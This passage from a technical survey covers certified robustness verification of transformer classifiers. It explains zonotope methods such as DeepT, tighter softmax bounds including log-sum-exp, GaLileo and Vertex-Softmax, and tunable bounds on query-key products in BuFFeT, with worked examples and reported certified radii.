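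Real scores seldom all change by the same amount, but the scores of one position all contain the same query, so they often share part of the change. However, the rewritten form needs more exponentials. For a row of 20 scores, the usual form needs 20 exponentials and the rewritten form needs 380, one for each ordered pair of different scores.

The exponential and the reciprocal are both functions of one variable, and a zonotope encloses each between parallel lines, as it does the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues object in *GaLileo* that DeepT still relaxes these functions one at a time, as CROWN-BaF does, and so ignores dependencies among the inputs of the softmax. The cancellation in $s_j-s_i$ preserves some of these dependencies, but it does not help once each exponential has its own new symbol, because the relaxation treats those symbols as independent.

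### Weights that must add up to 1

After the separate relaxations, the enclosure also contains impossible sets of weights whose total is not 1. DeepT removes some of them by imposing the sum as an equation on the noise symbols. Suppose the relaxation has produced

$$a_1=0.5+0.4\eta_1+0.1\eta_2,\qquad a_2=0.5-0.4\eta_1+0.1\eta_3.$$

The total is $1+0.1(\eta_2+\eta_3)$, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. Requiring it to equal 1 gives $\eta_3=-\eta_2$. With fixed values 3 and 2, the output of the head is

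$$3a_1+2a_2=2.5+0.4\eta_1+0.3\eta_2+0.2\eta_3,$$

which lies between 1.6 and 3.4. Substituting $-\eta_2$ for $\eta_3$ shrinks this to $2.5+0.4\eta_1+0.1\eta_2$, or 2.0 to 3.0.

The equation can also narrow a symbol's range. If the constant in $a_2$ were 0.6, the total could equal 1 only if $\eta_2+\eta_3=-1$. Both symbols would then have to lie between $-1$ and $0$, half their original range, and every later quantity that contains them would have a tighter bound. A pair of linear bounds can't be corrected this way because it has no named symbols.

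### Limiting the number of symbols

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2022) credits two of DeepT's techniques, the constraint on the softmax sum and the reduction of noise symbols, with improving its precision and speed. The reduction is necessary because every relaxation adds a symbol. With 20 words and 64 coordinates per value vector, one attention head has 400 scores, 400 softmax denominators, 400 reciprocals and 1,280 output sums. Relaxing them adds almost 2,500 symbols, even with only one symbol for the slack in each denominator.

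A layer with eight such heads would add about 20,000 symbols before its feed-forward part. Its output has 20 vectors of 512 coordinates, and each coordinate needs a coefficient for each symbol. Stored as four-byte numbers, these coefficients take up about 0.8 gigabytes, and the total grows with every layer. In the next layer, each dot product in the precise variant would involve 400 million pairs of symbols.

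Reduction replaces the less important symbols. For each neuron, it adds up the absolute values of their coefficients and gives the sum to a fresh symbol that belongs to that neuron alone. For example,

$$z_1=1+2\eta_1+0.1\eta_2-0.2\eta_3,\qquad z_2=3+\eta_1+0.1\eta_2+0.2\eta_3$$

become

$$z_1=1+2\eta_1+0.3\eta_4,\qquad z_2=3+\eta_1+0.3\eta_5.$$

Each neuron keeps its range, but $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$ no longer link the neurons. The bound on how far $z_1+z_2$ can lie from its centre therefore grows from 3.2 to 3.6. The result is still sound because the new set contains the old one.

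A heuristic chooses which symbols to replace, and this choice affects only how tight the bounds are. A natural rule is to keep the symbols with the largest coefficients, since they account for most of the correlation. Reduction adds one new symbol per neuron, so it saves memory only when it removes more symbols than there are neurons. A verifier can keep memory and computation per layer from growing with depth by limiting the number of symbols that enter each layer, but each reduction loses some correlations.

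### Results against CROWN-BaF

Bonaert and colleagues compared DeepT with CROWN-BaF on the same review datasets that Shi and colleagues had used, SST and Yelp. The code includes an example with an $\ell_2$ ball on a six-layer transformer, twice as deep as the deepest network in the CROWN-BaF experiments. According to *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, DeepT can certify average radii 28 times as large as the previous state of the art.

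This ratio depends on both the old and new bounds, so it can be large when the old bounds are weak, even if the new radii are small. CROWN-BaF's radii shrink quickly with depth, and if the average fell to 0.001 on some deep network, a 28-fold improvement would give only 0.028.

Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons as showing that DeepT is more precise than CROWN-BaF but slower. eth-sri's *DeepT*, the ETH Zurich research group's code repository, specifies a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory for the experiments that use only CROWN-BaF and DeepT's fast variant, and 24 gigabytes for reproducing all the experiments.

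Like Shi and colleagues, Bonaert and colleagues left the scaling step out of layer normalisation, so DeepT's figures also apply to simplified transformers.

DeepT is hard to rank against more recent verifiers. *GaLileo* reports radii up to 3.24 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, and Liu and colleagues still treated CROWN-BaF as the state of the art and used it as their baseline in 2026. The factors of 3.24 and 28 come from different networks, and CROWN-BaF's looseness varies greatly with depth, so the larger factor does not show that DeepT would certify larger radii on the same model.

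### Replacing every word at once

In a separate experiment, Bonaert and colleagues certified sentences against attacks that replace any number of words with synonyms. For each word, the verifier first encloses the vectors for the word and its synonyms in a zonotope. The simplest choice is a box with one symbol per coordinate, but a zonotope can be narrower. The vectors $(0,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ from the earlier example all lie on the segment $\eta_1\,(1,-1)$, which needs only one symbol and excludes the harmful corner $(-1,-1)$.

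Such an enclosure perturbs every word from the start, so no product in the first layer has a fixed factor, whereas some do in the experiments that perturb a single word. A word's synonyms can also lie far from it, and while the verifier can shrink a ball until a proof succeeds, it cannot shrink this set. Success also depends heavily on how the network was trained, as the SST-2 results of Xu and colleagues showed.

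*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports a high success rate for DeepT on sentences for which checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. Enumeration is exact, so it would also settle the sentences on which DeepT fails. DeepT's advantage is speed, and this advantage should increase with sentence length, because each additional word multiplies the number of combinations but adds only one position for a zonotope verifier to process.

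A factor of 1,000 is still modest for this problem. Enumerating every version of the 20-word sentence would take about 3,000 years, so certification would be about a million times faster even if it took a full day. The sentences used to measure the reported factor must therefore have had far fewer versions.

Bonaert and colleagues describe this as the first certification of transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. This claim needs qualifying because Xu and colleagues had already used IBP to certify against substitutions at every position, though only for a one-layer transformer and texts of at most 32 tokens.

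## Tighter bounds on the softmax

CROWN-BaF and DeepT bound the softmax in steps, relaxing the exponentials and the reciprocal of their sum separately. Each relaxation adds slack and passes on a range that is too wide, so the next relaxation has to hold for values that never occur. Later methods reduce this slack by bounding the softmax as a single function of all its scores.

### What the separate steps lose

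Consider one position's row of attention with three scores, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The first attention weight is

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{s_2-s_1}+e^{s_3-s_1}}.$$

Its exact range is 0.155 to 0.576, with the minimum at $s_1=0$, $s_2=s_3=1$ and the maximum at the opposite corner.

The stepwise method starts with the exponentials. Both differences $d=s_j-s_1$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. The tangent below $e^d$ must not fall below zero, so here it is $1+d$. At $d=-1$ the line is at 0, while the exponential is 0.37. The denominator therefore appears to go down to 1, although its true minimum is 1.74. The chord above the reciprocal then has to start at $1/1=1$, and the final upper bound is

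$$a_1\;\le\;1-0.155\,(2+s_2+s_3-2s_1).$$

At the centre of the box, where all scores are 0.5, this plane has height 0.689, while the true weight is 0.333. A plane's average height over a box equals its height at the centre, so this plane is on average looser than the constant bound 0.576, which needs no relaxation.

The problem gets worse in longer rows. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Dennis Wei and colleagues generated 100 random score boxes and sampled 1,000 points from each. Their stepwise baseline combined the best features of CROWN-BaF and DeepT. When each score could move by up to 1 in either direction, the upper plane for small weights was on average at least ten times as far from the softmax as the constant with 16 scores, and more than a hundred times as far with 128. When the scores could move by only 0.2, the plane with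 16 scores was closer to the softmax than the constant.

### Log-sum-exp bounds

Wei and colleagues replaced this chain of lines with curved bounds on the whole softmax and drew a tangent plane only at the end. Their first version still goes through the exponentials and the reciprocal. The second starts from the logarithm of the weight:

$$\log a_1=-\mathrm{LSE}(d),\qquad \mathrm{LSE}(d)=\log\sum_j e^{d_j},\qquad d_j=s_j-s_1.$$

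LSE, the log-sum-exp function, is convex, so $-\mathrm{LSE}$ is concave and needs no upper relaxation. Only the step from $\log a_1$ back to $a_1$ does. If $\underline a$ and $\overline a$ are the smallest and largest values of the weight, the chord of the exponential between $\log\underline a$ and $\log\overline a$ gives

$$a_1\;\le\;\underline a+\frac{\overline a-\underline a}{\log\overline a-\log\underline a}\,\bigl(-\mathrm{LSE}(d)-\log\underline a\bigr).$$

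The right-hand side is concave, so every tangent plane lies above it and is a valid linear upper bound.

The lower bound keeps the numerator $e^{s_1}$ exact and replaces each exponential in the denominator with its chord $\kappa_j$ over $[l_j,u_j]$:

$$a_1\;\ge\;\frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j\kappa_j(s_j)}.$$

A chord lies above the exponential, so replacing the exponentials in the denominator with chords makes the denominator too large, which makes the fraction too small. The resulting fraction is convex, so its tangent planes lie below it. On the three-score box, every chord is $1+1.718\,s_j$. The upper tangent plane at the centre is $0.400+0.214\,s_1-0.107\,s_2-0.107\,s_3$.

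The table gives the height of each bound at the centre of the box, where the true weight is 0.333.

| Bound on $a_1$ | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.155 | 0.576 |
| Stepwise planes | 0.227 | 0.689 |
| Tangent planes, exponential and reciprocal | 0.245 | 0.463 |
| Tangent planes, log-sum-exp | 0.296 | 0.400 |

Wei and colleagues proved that, of the two curved upper bounds, log-sum-exp is always at least as tight as exponential-reciprocal, which is always at least as tight as the stepwise plane. In their random boxes, the average gap between the upper bound and the softmax was about half as large with log-sum-exp as with exponential-reciprocal, regardless of the number of scores. For the lower bounds, they could prove the same ranking only for two scores, and they found a minority of exceptions in longer rows.

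Another lower bound, LSE\*, subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from all the others before drawing the chords. Most of the differences are negative, where the exponential is flat and a chord fits it well, but their ranges are wider than those of the original scores. LSE\* was better when one position received about 90% or more of the attention, and the plain version was better when attention was more spread out.

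Tangent planes lose some of the benefit of the curves, but a verifier like CROWN can use only planes. The curves require a convex solver, which took about 92 seconds per image in a separate experiment on small digit classifiers, versus 11 seconds with stepwise planes. They also do not provide a comparably good convex bound for the products in attention. For attention networks, Wei and colleagues therefore used the tangent planes in CROWN and counted how many examples it certified. The table shows some of the percentages certified for 500 handwritten digits (MNIST) and for film reviews (SST-2).

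| Network | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Stepwise | Exp.-reciprocal | LSE | LSE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Digits, medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Reviews | 0.04 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Reviews | 0.10 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Reviews | 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

The medium digit network's certified share more than doubled, while the review classifier's never rose by more than 2.2 points. The review classifier is an odd test of attention over text because it compresses the embeddings of its 50 input tokens into 16 numbers and arranges these as two vectors before the attention layer. Each softmax therefore has only two scores, and neither position corresponds to a word. The small digit network has the same attention block and gained 15 points, so the block's small size alone does not explain the weak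 result on reviews.

No single bound was best in every setting. Since each is sound, a verifier can try them all and accept a certificate from any. Using all the bounds certified 2,628 of 4,500 cases across the nine digit settings, compared with 2,572 for LSE\* alone. *STR-Cert* (2024), a verifier for vision transformers that recognize text in images, later adopted the log-sum-exp bounds in the same tangent-plane form.

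### GaLileo's planes and a gap in their proof

*GaLileo* uses a different construction, which applies to any function that is monotonic in each input. An attention weight qualifies because it rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its maximum over the score box is therefore at a known corner, where Zhang and colleagues set the upper plane equal to the function. They then choose the plane's slope for each score separately. Along the edge from that corner where only that score changes, they compare the function's slope at the corner with its average slope over the whole edge and use the smaller. The lower plane starts from the opposite corner and follows the same rule.

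GaLileo stays fast by treating scores one at a time. An ordinary relaxation distinguishes cases by where a curve bends. With three cases per score, a row of $n$ scores would require $3^n$ cases, whereas GaLileo needs only $2n$.

On the three-score box, the first weight reaches its maximum of 0.576 at $s_1=1$, $s_2=s_3=0$. Lowering $s_1$ reduces the weight by 0.243 on average over the edge, and at a rate of 0.244 at the corner. For $s_2$ and $s_3$ the corner slope, 0.122, is smaller than the average of 0.154. The rule therefore gives

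$$a_1\;\le\;0.576-0.243\,(1-s_1)-0.122\,s_2-0.122\,s_3.$$

This inequality fails at $s_1=0$, $s_2=s_3=1$, where the right-hand side is 0.089 but the weight is 0.155. The rule measures each slope with the other scores held at the corner. Raising $s_2$ and $s_3$ first reduces the weight to 0.333. Lowering $s_1$ then reduces it by only 0.178, but the plane subtracts 0.243.

Zhang and colleagues give a soundness proof for a more general rule, which takes the smallest slope along each edge. That rule gives 0.110 at the same corner, which is also below the true weight. The proof relies on the function increasing with its other inputs, but it also requires the function to rise at least as fast when those inputs are larger, and a softmax weight does not always do so. Taking the smallest slope over the entire box would be sound, though looser.

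Certified radii computed from the printed formulas are therefore not guaranteed. It is hard to check whether the code behind the published results uses exactly these formulas, because *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports that this code is not publicly available.

With that reservation, these are the average $\ell_2$ radii that Zhang and colleagues reported for one perturbed word, on 10 sentences per network.

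| Dataset | Layers | Hidden size | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 128 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 1.03 |
| SST | 6 | 128 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 1.34 |
| SST | 12 | 128 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 1.27 |
| Yelp | 3 | 128 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 1.32 |
| Yelp | 6 | 128 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 1.45 |
| Yelp | 6 | 512 | 0.0074 | 0.014 | 1.89 |

GaLileo's running times were about the same as CROWN-BaF's. Across all norms and network sizes in this comparison, the largest ratio was 2.91, below the 3.24 in the paper's abstract. GaLileo's radius on the 12-layer SST network was about a seventieth of its radius on the 3-layer network, so the new planes did little to stop the decline with depth.

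Zhang and colleagues also put their planes into a zonotope verifier and compared it with DeepT on Yelp transformers of hidden size 128. The average $\ell_2$ radius was 0.216 against DeepT's 0.194 with three layers, 0.078 against 0.088 with six, and 0.068 against 0.025 with twelve. A zonotope requires the lower and upper planes to be parallel, which leaves less freedom in choosing them than GaLileo's rule normally has.

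DeepT's figures in this comparison do not depend on the doubtful formulas. On six-layer Yelp networks of the same size, DeepT certified an average radius of 0.088, while CROWN-BaF certified 0.0056 and the linear-bound version of GaLileo 0.0081. With only 10 sentences per setting, the exact ratios are unreliable, but a tenfold difference suggests that preserving shared noise symbols matters more in these networks than finding a better plane for each softmax weight.

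### The exact minimum over a score box

A verifier rarely needs to know the range of a single attention weight. It needs a lower bound on the margin, to which a row of attention contributes a weighted sum

$$F(s)=\sum_{j=1}^K c_j\,a_j(s).$$

The coefficient $c_j$ measures how much attention to position $j$ raises the margin. It depends on that position's value vector and on the layers that follow. If the coefficient can vary, the verifier uses its lower bound, which is safe because attention weights are never negative. Planes that bound single attention weights must be valid for any coefficients, so they can't be tailored to the particular ones in use. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi instead minimise $F$ itself exactly over the score box.

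Let $y_j=e^{s_j}$, so that $F$ is the average of the coefficients with weights proportional to $y_j$. Now fix every $y_j$ except one, $y_i$. With $A=\sum_{j\ne i}c_jy_j$ and $D=\sum_{j\ne i}y_j$,

$$F=\frac{c_iy_i+A}{y_i+D},\qquad \frac{dF}{dy_i}=\frac{c_iD-A}{(y_i+D)^2}.$$

The numerator of the derivative does not contain $y_i$, so $F$ is monotonic in $y_i$ over its interval. At one end of the interval, $F$ is therefore no larger than at any point inside it. Moving the scores to such ends one at a time never increases $F$, so $F$ reaches its minimum at a corner of the box.

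A box with $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, but only $K+1$ of them need to be checked to find the minimum of $F$. The derivative can also be written as $(c_i-F)/(y_i+D)$, so raising a score moves the average toward that score's coefficient. Let $\rho$ be the minimum of $F$. At the minimum, every score with $c_i<\rho$ must be at its upper limit, since raising it further would lower the average, and every score with $c_i>\rho$ must be at its lower limit. A score with $c_i=\rho$ has no effect. If the coefficients are sorted from smallest to largest, the minimum is therefore reached with the first $m$ scores at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, for some $m$ between 0 and $K$.

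This leaves $K+1$ candidates, which Vertex-Softmax checks as follows:

1. Sort the positions by coefficient, smallest first.
2. Compute $e^{l_j}$ and $e^{u_j}$ for every position. Subtracting the largest upper limit from all scores beforehand prevents overflow and leaves the result unchanged.
3. Compute running sums of $e^{u_j}$ and $c_je^{u_j}$ from the front of the list, and of $e^{l_j}$ and $c_je^{l_j}$ from the back.
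4. For each $m$, combine the sums into the value of $F$ at that corner, and return the smallest.

Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows as $K\log K$. For a row of 128 scores, the algorithm compares 129 of the roughly $3\times10^{38}$ corners.

For the three scores between 0 and 1, let the coefficients be $-1$, $0$ and $1$.

| Scores at their upper limit | $(s_1,s_2,s_3)$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
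| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| first | (1, 0, 0) | $(1-e)/(e+2)=-0.364$ |
| first two | (1, 1, 0) | $(1-e)/(2e+1)=-0.267$ |
| all | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The exact minimum is $-0.364$. Bounding each weight separately gives $-0.576+0.155=-0.421$, because it combines the largest possible $a_1$, which requires $s_2=0$, with the smallest possible $a_3$, which requires $s_2=1$. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would not rule out this combination, since $a_2=0.269$ completes the total and lies within its own range. The log-sum-exp planes at the centre of the box also give $-0.421$. However, a plane is a function of the scores, so slack can still cancel when the verifier expresses the scores in terms of the input, whereas Vertex-Softmax returns the exact minimum as a single number.

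### What the exact minimum adds in practice

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the algorithm into a CROWN-style verifier, Vertex-CROWN, and tested it on image classifiers that split an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified MNIST digits that each method certified. Every pixel could change by up to $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

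| Task | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The increase from 20.3% to 77.8% is an average over three trained networks. The baseline is standard CROWN, which ignores the coefficients when relaxing the softmax, and other improved bounds may achieve much of the same gain. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested the log-sum-exp bounds on synthetic rows of attention, where the advantage was smaller. The certified share rose from 12.8% to 18.0% with 4 scores and from 2.3% to 5.3% with 8.

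With 16 scores, the exact method certified 0.7% of the 600 synthetic cases, and with 32 or more, neither method certified any. A row of 32 scores corresponds to a review of 32 tokens, the maximum in most of the text experiments so far. The decline in certified cases is partly due to the test cases, whose margins shrink as rows get longer. The lowest margins that an attack found averaged 0.25 with 4 scores, 0.07 with 32 and 0.01 with 128. The certified lower bounds also became looser, averaging $-0.20$, $-0.47$ and $-0.53$ for the same row lengths.

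They had to reimplement GaLileo to compare it with Vertex-Softmax on the same synthetic rows. With 16 scores, their GaLileo-style bound averaged $-0.460$, between the log-sum-exp bound of $-0.539$ and the exact minimum of $-0.428$. It took 19 seconds in total, against 0.03 for Vertex-Softmax. The original GaLileo program may produce different figures.

Whether Vertex-CROWN certified more cases than verifiers that do more work on the whole network depended on the setting. On 24 cases with four tokens and $\epsilon=0.05$, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5%, while α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound verifier limited to ten minutes per case each certified 50.0%. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 seconds per case, α-CROWN 1.5 seconds and branch and bound 268 seconds. On a larger block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more cases than Vertex-CROWN at $\epsilon=0.03$ (41.0% to 33.7%) but fewer at $\epsilon=0.05$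 (6.7% to 16.3%).

Adding a feed-forward part after attention reduced the benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, such a network classified 70.8% of test images correctly. At $\epsilon=0.02$, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images, and taking the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds raised this to 14.0%. On a digit network of the same size, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11. Sorting took 0.0002 seconds of that, and bounding the scores, the values and the later layers took nearly all the rest.

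All the trained networks in these tests classify images and have a single attention block, without layer normalisation. The optimum is exact for the score box of any transformer, but the certified percentages are weak evidence about text models with several layers.

### Why score intervals allow nothing better

Vertex-Softmax computes the smallest value of $F$ on the score box. No sound method that receives only the coefficients and score intervals can return a larger lower bound, because every point in the box is consistent with that information and the bound must hold at all of them. In the three-score example, a method that returned $-0.35$ would be wrong about any network whose scores can reach $(1,0,0)$, and the intervals alone can't rule out such a network. Ataei also describes the Vertex-Softmax bound as the tightest that score intervals allow.

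Further progress therefore requires either narrower intervals, which depend on how well the verifier bounds the products of queries and keys, or information that intervals do not contain, such as how the scores relate to each other. For example, if the three scores always rise and fall together, $F$ is always 0, but the score box still gives $-0.364$. Like DeepT, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tightens its softmax bounds by tracking the differences between scores directly. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies the idea to softmax outputs in neural controllers. It expresses all the weights in the same symbols, so that a difference between two weights reflects how one falls as the other rises.

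The coefficients also add slack, because they come from value vectors that vary with the same input as the scores. Replacing each coefficient with its lower bound amounts to assuming that every value is at its worst whatever the scores are. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured this loss on tiny artificial problems, where a dense grid of inputs gives a close estimate of the true minimum. For a single row of attention, the bound was 0.205 too low on average, even with the exact softmax minimum. Ignoring relations between scores caused 0.048 of this gap. The other 0.157 came from bounding the values separately, and only a bound that couples scores and values can remove it.

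## Tighter bounds on products, and the search for exact answers

Score intervals get narrower when the verifier bounds the products of queries and keys more tightly. CROWN-BaF always bounds a product with the same pair of planes, although a second pair is equally tight on average. BuFFeT, a verifier by Liu and colleagues, chooses between the two pairs or mixes them.

### The second pair of planes

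Suppose again that $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Call CROWN-BaF's upper plane $U_1$ and its mirror image $U_2$:

$$U_1=u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y,\qquad U_2=l_yx+u_xy-u_xl_y.$$

Their heights above the true product are

$$U_1-xy=(u_y-y)(x-l_x),\qquad U_2-xy=(u_x-x)(y-l_y).$$

Neither gap is negative anywhere in the box, so both planes are sound. Averaged over the box, each gap equals a quarter of the product of the two widths. The planes differ only in where they are loose, as in the earlier example with $x$ in $[1,3]$ and $y$ in $[2,4]$, where $U_1=4x+y-4$ and $U_2=2x+3y-6$.

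| $(x,y)$ | True product | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 7 | 7 |

At $(3,2)$, $U_2$ is exact and $U_1$ is too high by 4, and the reverse is true at $(1,4)$. The two lower planes switch in the same way at the other two corners, where the inexact plane is too low by 4.

Using the lower of the two upper planes at each point would reduce the average gap in this box from 1 to one third. But the resulting surface has a crease, and a LiRPA verifier can only propagate planes. If it kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially.

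Liu and colleagues get back to a single plane by writing the creased surface with a ReLU:

$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, can only raise this surface, so the result is still a valid upper bound:

$$U_\alpha=U_1-\alpha\,(U_1-U_2)=(1-\alpha)\,U_1+\alpha\,U_2.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is CROWN-BaF's plane, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the mirror image. The lower planes can be blended in the same way. A weighted average of two upper bounds is always an upper bound, so the ReLU isn't needed to show that the blend is valid. The rewriting is useful because it connects the blend to earlier research. It makes $\alpha$ the slope of a line below a ReLU, and there are established methods for choosing such slopes.

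A blend of the two planes can give a tighter bound than either plane alone. In the earlier example with $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$, the planes become $U_1=7+3t$ and $U_2=7-t$, with maxima of 10 and 8. With $\alpha=0.75$, the terms in $t$ cancel and the upper bound is 7, compared with a true maximum of 6.25.

### Choosing the blend

r-BuFFeT, the simpler version of the verifier, uses CROWN's rule for the lower line of a ReLU. It computes a range $[l,u]$ for $U_1-U_2$ and sets $\alpha=1$ if $u>|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ if $|l|>u$.

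Taken literally, this rule always produces a tie. The printed formula for the range lets $x$ and $y$ vary independently between their limits, so the range is always symmetric, from minus the product of the two widths to plus that product ($-4$ to $4$ in the example). Since r-BuFFeT's results differ from CROWN-BaF's, the program must either use ranges that reflect how $x$ and $y$ vary together or break the ties in some other way.

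The other version, o-BuFFeT, searches for good values of $\alpha$ by gradient descent. Liu and colleagues took this idea from α-CROWN, which tunes the lower slopes of ordinary ReLUs. To see why tuning helps, take the earlier function $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, now for $x$ between $-1$ and $0.9$. CROWN's rule gives the first ReLU slope 0 and the second slope 1, so the lower bound is $f(x)\ge -x$, which falls to $-0.9$. With general slopes $a_1$ and $a_2$, the bound is

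$$f(x)\;\ge\;(a_1-a_2)\,x,$$

and its minimum is $-0.9\,(a_2-a_1)$ as long as $a_1<a_2$. The derivative with respect to $a_1$ is positive, so gradient steps raise $a_1$ until the slopes are equal. The bound is then 0, the true minimum. CROWN's rule sets each slope separately and cannot take account of how the two errors combine.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any step. An ordinary optimiser from neural network training is therefore safe to use, even though it isn't guaranteed to find the best slopes. o-BuFFeT uses the optimiser Adam to minimise $\log(1+e^{-L})$, where $L$ is the lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as $L$ is positive. Each step takes about as much computation as one complete run of CROWN-BaF, because changing $\alpha$ in one layer changes the ranges in all later layers.

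For a 20-word sentence, the attention scores of one layer with eight heads contain about 205,000 products, each with two $\alpha$ values to tune, one for its upper plane and one for its lower plane. When only one word can change, most of the $\alpha$ values in the first layer have no effect, because nearly all of that layer's planes are already exact.

### Results on reviews and TinyBERT

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten networks. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp, with hidden size 512 and no scaling step in their layer normalisation. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer encoder trained to imitate the much larger BERT. On each network, they measured certified $\ell_1$ radii for single words in 140 tasks.

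With one layer, both versions certified about the same radii as CROWN-BaF on SST and slightly larger ones on Yelp. The advantage grew with depth, as expected if the blend matters mainly from the second layer on. With six layers, r-BuFFeT's radius was up to 1.8 times CROWN-BaF's, and o-BuFFeT's was up to 3.6 times CROWN-BaF's. On TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. These maximum ratios come from single tasks, and the typical gain is smaller.

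The search takes much longer than a single run of the verifier. The table gives the average time per task on SST, in seconds.

| Network | CROWN-BaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.7 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 973.5 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281.1 |

At these speeds, 140 tasks on the six-layer network take CROWN-BaF about 27 minutes and o-BuFFeT about 38 hours on two workstation graphics cards. Across all ten networks, the tuning makes o-BuFFeT take 34 to 97 times as long as CROWN-BaF, and this ratio does not increase with depth.

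Neither version beat CROWN-BaF on every task. r-BuFFeT certified smaller radii on a few tasks with the six-layer Yelp network and with TinyBERT, which shows that its rule can pick the worse plane. o-BuFFeT certified a smaller radius on one task, with a three-layer Yelp network. The search must have failed there, because setting every $\alpha$ to 0 reproduces CROWN-BaF exactly.

The search seems to waste much of its time reaching bounds as good as those CROWN-BaF provides without a search. In one run that Liu and colleagues plotted, o-BuFFeT started from random values of $\alpha$, reached a positive margin after about 100 steps and passed CROWN-BaF's margin only after about 600. In another, CROWN-BaF failed to certify the radius and o-BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps. Starting the search from CROWN-BaF's planes would be an easy improvement, which Liu and colleagues propose as future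 work.

The main comparison sets BuFFeT against only one other verifier, CROWN-BaF, which was published in 2020. It leaves out DeepT, GaLileo and α,β-CROWN. The factor of 3.6 therefore measures how much tightness CROWN-BaF's fixed planes can lose, but it does not show how BuFFeT ranks among current verifiers.

One small comparison tested the tuned product planes against a newer method, the log-sum-exp bounds on the softmax. It measured the lower bound on the margin for the three-layer SST network at a fixed radius, with up to 100 steps of tuning starting from CROWN-BaF's planes. The softmax bounds raised the margin's lower bound by an average of 1.2%, the tuned product planes by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. These gains are small, but the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate ones, which suggests that the methods remove different errors.

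### Earlier tunable planes

Two other papers had already proposed the same blend. One of them, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, first appeared in 2024 and adds tunable planes for products to α,β-CROWN. The method in its appendix mixes the two pairs with a weight between 0 and 1, as BuFFeT does. α,β-CROWN also tunes the slopes of the network's ReLUs, which BuFFeT sets by a fixed rule, so it would have been the most informative baseline for BuFFeT.

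The other, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, is by Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Huang and colleagues who certified classifiers against typos. They explain why a plane with the smallest average gap can be a poor choice. A certificate depends on the bound at the worst input in the perturbation set, which usually corresponds to one region of each product's box, and a plane that is tight on average may be loose there. The average gap is also the same for all blends, so they differ only in their effect on the final margin, which depends on the rest of the network.

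Huang and colleagues also tried a second family of planes. They derived the curved quadratic surface that lies above the product with the smallest average gap, subject to bending downward everywhere, so that any tangent plane to it is a valid upper bound. In the box from the example, this surface is

$$xy-\tfrac12(x-2)^2-\tfrac12(y-3)^2+1.$$

Its average gap is 2/3, compared with 1 for a plane and 1/3 for the creased surface. The verifier tunes the point where the tangent plane touches it.

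A short calculation shows that no plane in this family is tighter than the blend. The tangent at the centre of the box is the equal mixture of $U_1$ and $U_2$. The tangent at $(2.5,2.5)$ is $2x+3y-5.5$, which is parallel to $U_2$ and lies 0.5 above it. In general, for every tangent plane there is a blend that lies on or below it throughout the box. The tangents could still be useful if they were easier to optimize by gradient descent.

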